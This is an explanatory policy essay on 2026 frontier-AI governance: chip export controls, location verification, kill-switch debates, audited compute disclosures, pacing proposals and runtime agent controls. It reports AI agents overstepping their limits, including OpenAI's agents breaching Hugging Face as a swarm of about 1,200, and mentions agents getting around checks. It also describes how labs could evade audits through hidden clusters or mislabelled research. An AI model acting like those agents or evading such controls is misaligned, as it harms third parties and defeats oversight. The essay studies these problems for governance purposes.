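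The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to prohibit such rentals. BIS now holds that its 2023 rules already prohibited them, which surprised lawyers who had read its earlier advice. A company that loses business could ask a court to decide. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law by late November and will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it.

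### Export controls depend on who grants the licences

Export licences are the oldest and firmest of these measures, but the law gives the government of the day wide discretion over them. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could sell to China.

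November's rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Congress now wants to take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. On 3 December the last of the responsible committee chairs agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, though none had yet done so.

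The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the ban in an updated draft as permanent. The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already left the United States.

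The third bill is a response to smuggling. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under a separate bill, people who report illegal exports could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed that bill in May and sent it to the House. A reward can encourage someone who knows where the chips went, such as a warehouse manager, to come forward, which inspecting paperwork would not do.

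### Finding out where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year. Supporters on the House committee on China described this as location verification, but the text lets the department choose from inspections, declarations by companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

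The weakest option might achieve very little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March text refers to "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors will come can borrow chips or move them, which is why surprise matters in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording supports the point, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem by ordering unannounced visits.

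Signals from the chip are harder to fake. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The computer measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, and light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear nearer as long as the key can't leave the chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which warehouse in Singapore it is in.

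In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not comment.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced something close to the disputed technology. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that NVIDIA will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. A program on each server sends hardware data to NVIDIA, and the system uses communication delays to check whether the chips are where they should be. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. It also plans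 physical inspections.

This is a company policy that NVIDIA could drop, and NVIDIA announced it three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about export compliance. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool supports cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and offers weaker proof that a chip is genuine on the older generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A smuggler would not run the program, so the useful sign would be a chip that stops reporting, and somebody would have to go and look for it.

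A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A customer in Beijing can remotely use a chip that never leaves an approved building in Malaysia, so location checks and customer checks each detect problems that the other misses.

### Should a chip have an off switch?

Some researchers want hardware that can restrict how chips are used as well as report it. Chips that train a large model together need very fast connections, so a manufacturer could limit how fast a chip exchanges data outside a small group. Small groups would still work normally, but thousands of chips could not train one model efficiently. A related 2026 design would produce chips suited only to inference. Other mechanisms would let someone disable a chip remotely, or make it stop when a licence expires. Sastry and colleagues discuss several such ideas and warn that some still need fundamental research.

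NVIDIA argued against remote switches in August 2025, a week after Chinese regulators summoned it over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists uses of its chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A switch that lets a government turn off such a chip would also be a target for criminals and hostile states. NVIDIA called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

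The company's main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the company's argument against the comparison with phones that owners can locate or erase remotely. Users can turn off the phone software and manufacturers can repair it, but a fault in the hardware lasts as long as the chip.

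NVIDIA had a strong commercial motive, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Its security argument is sound against a secret, permanent switch in every chip, but proponents of on-chip controls mostly want other mechanisms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argues that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology. A location check can't turn anything off. A licence that expires needs no hidden command channel, and the buyer would know about it from the start. Controls limited to large data centres, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would also not affect medical scanners.

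These replies don't resolve the Clipper problem. Somebody has to hold the keys that renew the licences, and a thief who stole them could unlock smuggled chips or threaten to shut down a rival's data centre. Requiring several parties to approve each decision makes theft harder, but it also makes a disagreement among them more likely to stop a legitimate customer's chips. The chips would also have to withstand an owner who can take them apart in a laboratory, a threat that ordinary security features rarely face.

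In December 2026, no government was close to requiring an off switch. But the distinction NVIDIA drew in 2025 between optional software and compulsory hardware has become less clear. Its Sentry monitor runs on separate hardware and can cut off an agent, but customers choose whether to use it. Fleet Intelligence is software that NVIDIA can repair, as the company said it should be, yet a neocloud in Singapore must now use it to comply with NVIDIA's rules.

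## Proposals of 2026 to limit what frontier compute is used for

Export licences and location checks leave a chip's owner free to decide what to run on it. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would regulate what the handful of companies that build the most advanced models can run on their chips.

### The calls to pace AI development

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI systems of a given capability are developed. Asking for these tools is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

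The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that many people probably felt a general unease for several reasons. He named misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He linked the two because a developer would be handing its research over to a system whose aims are unclear.

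On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

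These endorsements didn't commit anyone to a particular speed. A company that slows down also risks losing customers to rivals that only claim to have slowed down, so it needs a way to check whether they have.

### Reporting what the chips are doing

In November, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, suggested "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company would regularly report how much of its compute goes to each purpose, and an outside auditor would verify the report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure.

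The company first logs every job that runs on its chips and counts the chip-hours. It converts these into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one. For a research job, the company also records the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or agents that the job started.

AI models and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve the company's models, called capabilities research, and those that don't. Experiments with algorithms, preparing training data and training itself all count as capabilities research, even when they also help safety. So does using coding agents inside the company for any of this work. The company publishes the totals, for instance every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classed as capabilities research.

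The log would record a request from the invoice agent as service to a customer, along with the access key, the model and the amount of text. It would include the text itself only if the customer allowed the developer to keep it. This protects the invoices, but it could also let the developer hide AI research. A friendly company could open a customer account, have the model do the research there and pass the results back to the developer.

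In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) reduces the auditor's work to two checks: that the visible jobs match the reported totals, and that the company has no other compute. He argues that nearly every rule for pacing needs both. Suppose a law barred companies from using a new model for research in its first three months. The auditor would have to know that none of the company's own machines was running the model for research, that nobody was using it for research through an outside account, and that no chips were missing from the inventory. A law requiring safeguards would face the same difficulty, because a company could switch them off on machines the auditor didn't know about.

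The argument is strongest for the inventory of chips. A rule that only delayed very large training runs might not need a label for every job, since such runs need many closely connected chips for months. Lifland argues that this kind of rule would work badly, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay and the company would put all the improvements into its next model at once. He calls this build-up a "software overhang". Others could also steal the unused improvements. To prevent the build-up, a rule has to limit experiments as well as training runs, and experiments are much harder to tell apart from other work.

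Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. A company limited to 15% of its compute could then use 21% if the auditor missed 6% of the total. They also expect some false reports from staff who do not deliberately lie but choose the more convenient label in doubtful cases.

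In August, the same group had proposed a way to address the labelling problem. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results of that research. A company that counted capabilities work as safety research would then be giving that work to its competitors. The November version gives companies more privacy, so it depends more on the auditor's judgement.

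Hidden machines remain a problem for both versions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a company could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then train the resulting model on its large, monitored one. Running a model for research takes relatively few chips, so the auditors would need to cover nearly all of the chips.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in documents where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move the figures into financial reports.

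### Shifting compute from research to customers

Once outsiders can trust the figures, a company or government could set a limit on them. A blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of one company before and after such a shift.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
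| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the company later uses for training. The paper counts it towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% before and 20% after.

If the company has a million chips, the number used for capabilities research falls from 640,000 to 190,000, while the number serving customers rises from 190,000 to 510,000. The company doesn't have to leave more chips unused and can earn money with those it moves, whereas halting all training without such a shift would leave expensive machines idle. But the extra capacity brings in money only if customers want more than two and a half times as much service at a price that covers its cost. It would also let enterprises run many more agents, so this kind of pacing would increase the need for controls on individual agents.

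Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. This cap is stricter than the 20% cap in their example, and the estimate assumes that companies comply from the start.

If a company's total compute triples every year, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% takes its research compute back to the level of about 16 months earlier. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers keep what they have learned and can get more out of each experiment when chips are scarce. It could be longer if most new ideas can only be shown to work in large experiments. The main uncertainty in the estimate is therefore how far ideas can replace experiments.

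*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some independent support for the link between compute and progress. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the length of task a model could complete rose steadily with its training compute, and the relationship was about the same in both. But the paper is about slower growth in compute, and a sudden cut in the share of compute that one company uses for research could have a different effect.

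Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that year to negotiate a lasting international agreement. An earlier essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, also recommended a hard cap on research compute. It found significant downsides in the better-known alternatives, including taxes on the text that models produce, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training.

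### A pause built into the chips

More than two dozen researchers went further in October and proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Owners would gradually retire the old chips. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that the new chips could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety standards.

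Something similar already exists on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model permanently built into its circuits. Taalas says it produces text about 74 times as fast as an NVIDIA H200, but nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. Although the model is fixed, the chip can hold small add-ons that adjust it.

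The argument that limits could be enforced starts with how few companies supply advanced chip production. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), ASML makes all the machines for the finest lithography, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips. Governments could therefore halt production by acting at a few sites, and a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. According to a Mint article by three of the pause plan's authors, shipping one ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

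*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that monitoring new production is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes that he and his co-authors on the plan think governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian suggests using tax records, since businesses report expensive equipment to get a deduction. That should work well for companies' chips, but tax records would not reveal chips that a government wanted to keep secret.

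The best reply in the paper is that a cheat would need many chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If the world has ten million such chips and inspectors miss one in a thousand, training a model like Astra on the 10,000 they miss would take more than three years, and training a better one would take longer.

This margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. After two years at that rate, the hidden chips could train a model like Astra in three to five months. A pause would slow the improvement because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but they could still think and run small tests. Mint acknowledges that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and that the length of the pause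 depends on this.

The cost is also uncertain. Krueger says the plan would not ruin the American economy, because companies could keep selling access to existing models. The paper adds that a pause would make chips like the HC1 more attractive, since the model built into them would no longer be out of date within months. But owners would have to replace working training chips, and a dangerous fault in a built-in model might force the developer to replace those chips too. The paper also warns that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

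The plan also needs both the United States and China to agree. Holliday says he and his colleagues studied only the case in which both want a pause as long as each can verify the other's compliance. Krueger's claim that the plan would work without trusting China is true in the sense that compliance could be verified, but China would still have to consent. According to Fithian, countries that control parts of the supply chain could slow down an unwilling superpower, though imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. Both governments have so far declined to slow AI through regulation, and Holliday says political will may be the hardest part.

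### Limits on what a model can do

OpenAI's leaders prefer limits based on measurements of the model. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he didn't say where the first limit should be.

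To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next:

```
perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × ... × pN))^(1/N)
```

Here p1 to pN are the probabilities for the N tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers can predict a planned model's perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, so the limit could apply before training starts.

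Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). One reason is that models divide text into different tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity for that word is 16. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, although both give the whole word the same probability. Developers could agree on a common test text and measure perplexity per character, but a model can still get much better at writing software or finding security flaws through later training without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

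Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They fear that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first test would concern whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time. As UA.News notes, the statement doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

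Amodei had published the second part of his essay a few hours earlier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

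1. Developers assess a frontier model's risks before they train it, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
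5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models, which is close to the AI Futures Project's plan. According to UA.News, he prefers capability thresholds set by an agency. As with training thresholds, capabilities are a closer measure of the danger than compute, but nobody can test them before the model exists.

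The proposals also differ on the length of the waiting period. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies should do AI research using only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, a wait at least three times as long as Amodei's.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

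Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had also already told investors on 26 October, before its shares began trading, that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

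An audited compute report would partly address this objection, because a large training run that hadn't started wouldn't appear in it. The report could also show how much other research had continued. Anthropic didn't stop its smaller experiments, and Lifland expects a software overhang in that situation, so the next model may make up some of the lost time.

### Opponents on both sides

President Trump could veto a pacing law, and The Straits Times reports that he has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. His administration has accepted some oversight, however. Amodei notes that the White House accord of September called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes, and according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June. A mandatory industry-wide slowdown would go much further than either measure.

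David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a similar criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam also asks who would control a regulator with the power to stop AI models. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to comply. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would face costs that the leaders did not have while they were growing. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public.

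Competition with China is the more serious objection. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year delay could erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from the answers of American models and would have fewer American advances to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies depend on American work, but it doesn't show that they would slow down as much as American ones.

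Other critics consider the developers' plans too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same. Krueger wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, and reads the November elections as support for one. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, but people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without wanting to stop AI research. The polls he cites, in which Americans favour a pause, are better evidence for his claim.

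## What agent controls and compute controls can each see and stop

A moratorium on training would leave existing models running, so the invoice agent would keep paying suppliers. A company could confine all its agents perfectly without preventing a developer elsewhere from training a far more dangerous model.

| Question | Agent controls | Compute controls | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
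| What do they regulate? | Single actions, such as a payment or a connection | Chips, data centres and large training runs | An action has to pass through software; a large training run needs a lot of hardware |
| When do they apply? | Just before an action or during it | Before a chip ships, around training, and at a model's release | A permission rule needs a specific request; an export licence needs only a buyer |
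| Who holds the switch? | The enterprise, with the developer and the infrastructure vendor behind it | Governments, which rely on chip and cloud companies to carry out the rules | The enterprise owns the accounts; few companies make the chips or rent them out |
| What can an outsider verify? | Very little without the enterprise's policies and logs | Roughly how many chips a site has and how much power it draws, but not what it computes | Policies and logs are private; data centres are large and visible |
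| What happens to someone who refuses? | Usually nothing, and the agent runs without the controls | No licence, no further chips or a fine, but delivered chips keep working | Hardly any law requires agent controls; export and training rules are law |
| How do they fail? | The rules permit a harmful action, or the agent finds a way around the check | The dangerous model is small, already public or on hidden chips | A rule covers what its author foresaw; a count of operations measures size, not purpose |

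Refusal matters most where somebody intends harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but that readiness assumes that a cooperative company runs the model and that users have low to medium skill. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

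### A swarm of agents measured in FLOP

A dangerous operation may need little compute. The illustrative calculation below uses the size of the group that gathered before the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents. It assumes that each agent produces 100 tokens a second on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and that all of them run continuously for three days.

```
1,200 agents × 100 tokens per second         = 120,000 tokens per second
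120,000 × 100 billion parameters × 2 FLOP    = 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second
2.4 × 10^16 × 259,200 seconds (three days)   ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP
10^26 ÷ (6.2 × 10^21)                        ≈ 16,000
```

California's threshold for a training run, 10^26 FLOP, is about 16,000 times the swarm's total. The swarm would have to run for more than 130 years to use that much. The calculation ignores the compute needed to process input, which can be considerable because agents reread their context. Even if this raised the total a hundredfold, the threshold would still be about 160 times larger.

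The swarm would not need many chips either. At full speed, 24 H100s could perform 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second. Chips usually run far more slowly when generating text, but even at a tenth of full speed 240 would be enough, about a third of the number at which the November export rule starts to require a licence.

A training threshold therefore can't detect such a group, and was not designed to. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the since-revoked American reporting order and the British guidance all omit inference, which can partly replace training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

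*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of a model's performance. That would describe the model better, but a limit on total inference would be a poor way to find dangerous agents, because harmless services may use more inference than dangerous ones. On the same model, a chatbot that gives ten million people 10,000 tokens each per day would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP daily, more than three times what the swarm uses in three days, even if people used it only for harmless tasks such as correcting homework.

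A runtime could easily detect the swarm if all the agents ran inside it. It could log 1,200 agents connecting to the same message board and block them, whatever the FLOP count. But it can't detect what is being trained on other machines. Even if one of its agents starts a training job through an approved tool, the log may show only a permitted request, not whether the job is training a small spam filter or part of the next frontier model.

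### Huang's case for engineering first

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA argues that runtime controls should come before much new regulation. He spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had made his case for slowing down earlier in the same keynote. Huang replied that the industry needed no new laws or regulations. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he thinks that market forces are enough and that a company that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and continue.

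He gave a fuller version on 28 September, when NVIDIA launched its safety platform. Anadolu Agency's *Nvidia CEO hopes rogue AI is ‘engineering problem,’ otherwise ‘not solvable’* reports that he thinks it would be a shame to regulate a young technology before anyone understands it. *Segurança de agentes de IA é problema de engenharia solucionável* (2026) adds that he expects regulation to increase as the technology matures. His first rule for enterprises is to remove all of an agent's rights, then grant only those each task requires. He compares OpenShell to a web browser, which isolates the programs it runs from the user's files.

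Huang doesn't set out his premises one by one, but his conclusion seems to need five:

1. AI does harm through actions that software can block.
2. The controls cover every route to those actions.
3. Everyone who runs a capable agent installs the controls.
4. The people who write the policies get them right.
5. The controls improve as fast as the agents do.

The premise that harm comes through actions fits the deleted database, the break-ins and the forged invoice, since each involved a command, a connection or a payment. It doesn't fit harm that a person carries out with the model's help. Tom's Hardware points out that the debate about rogue agents hardly touches on powerful AI in the hands of attackers. It cites researchers who used AI to create 16 viruses that had never existed in nature. That was controlled medical research, but if a model gives somebody a dangerous design as text, the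 runtime has no forbidden connection to block. Preventing that requires the developer's training and filters, or a check on who may use the model.

*Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) calls OpenShell "watertight", but a flaw in another NVIDIA product gives reason for caution. In 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a program escape from its container, the kind of isolation on which many sandboxes rely (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). This doesn't prove that OpenShell has a similar flaw, but it supports NVIDIA's case for a monitor on a separate processor. It also means that a lab shouldn't test a dangerous model on the assumption that one sandbox will contain it.

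Agent controls can stop an agent only if its operator uses them. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, who said NVIDIA's platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier labs had used it early in their model evaluations. Some developers are now adopting it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is adding OpenShell and BlueField to its service for hosting Claude agents, and that SpaceXAI uses the platform with its Grok models. OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, did not appear on the public list of partners, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'*, although both OpenAI and NVIDIA say OpenAI is involved. An attacker who runs an open model would have no reason to install the controls.

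Huang relies on the market and on liability to persuade careless operators. Townhall's opinion piece *NVIDIA Just Launched a Market-Based Answer to ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) makes the same argument, saying that companies that cut corners lose customers and money. Market pressure works when the customer suffers the harm, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a third party suffered and OpenAI's customers could carry on as before. Clubic's *IA dangereuses* reports that Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, interviewing Huang, objected that legal liability had not prevented the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

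**Correct policies.** Removing all rights first is sound advice, because an oversight then makes a task fail instead of leaving the agent with access it shouldn't have. But the comparison with a browser makes agents seem easier to secure than they are. A browser can keep two websites apart because neither normally needs the other's data, whereas the invoice agent is useful only because it connects the mailbox, the accounts system and the bank. The forged invoice exploits that connection. Browsers also don't stop people from typing their passwords into a fake bank's website, which is closer to what happens when an agent accepts a forged invoice.

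Huang's best support for the premise that controls keep up comes from the chip industry. He told Klein that NVIDIA puts 80% of its research and development into verification (checking that a design works), according to 董's article *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* on a Chinese financial news site. He thinks AI labs do roughly the reverse, with 80% on capabilities and 20% on safety evaluation, and that they should gradually turn the ratio around.

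But chip engineers verify a design against a written specification before they manufacture it. Nobody has a complete specification for how a general agent should behave, so more testing would help labs but wouldn't give them the same assurance. Huang's figures also weaken his case against regulation. If labs spend four times as much on capabilities as on safety, the controls are unlikely to keep up by themselves, and the only things he names that would change the ratio are the market and liability.

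Huang says that if rogue AI isn't an engineering problem, "it's not solvable". That leaves out the option of not building or running a system until somebody can control it, which he accepts elsewhere. He told Klein that labs which can't contain their experiments would have to shut down, and *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he supported auditors. His position is therefore stricter than the slogan about new laws suggests, but somebody has to determine when a lab has lost control. Closing a lab that refuses to shut down would probably mean cutting off its computing power, which is a compute control, though this is an inference and Huang has not proposed it.

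### NVIDIA's conflict of interest

Mother Jones objects that, given Huang's remarks, NVIDIA is in effect presenting its safety platform as an alternative to regulation. Townhall interprets the launch the same way but welcomes it as proof that safety doesn't require a large federal bureaucracy. However, the software itself would work equally well under strict laws.

Huang says he opposes certain demands, not regulation as such. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he would support more rules for products such as self-driving taxis if the existing ones have gaps. He opposes exempting AI labs from antitrust and liability law. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could work together on safety. Huang also denies that safety and capability are separate goals, and according to 董, he said unsafe technology isn't advanced.

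Huang's answer works well for products but is weak on research. Klein pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face breach weren't yet available to the public, so a rule about products wouldn't have covered them. Huang replied that the lab should find the cause and change its test methods. Roach reports that the existing laws Huang wants applied mostly take effect after the damage is done. Huang also supports auditors, but no general law requires a lab to admit them.

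NVIDIA would lose money from a slowdown. Hong notes that rapid AI development increases demand for chips, and that more protection against rogue agents would too. According to 董, Huang expects computing to grow perhaps a billionfold, with agents responsible for much of it. Tom's Hardware says that, for these reasons, Huang's advocacy can't be seen as completely altruistic.

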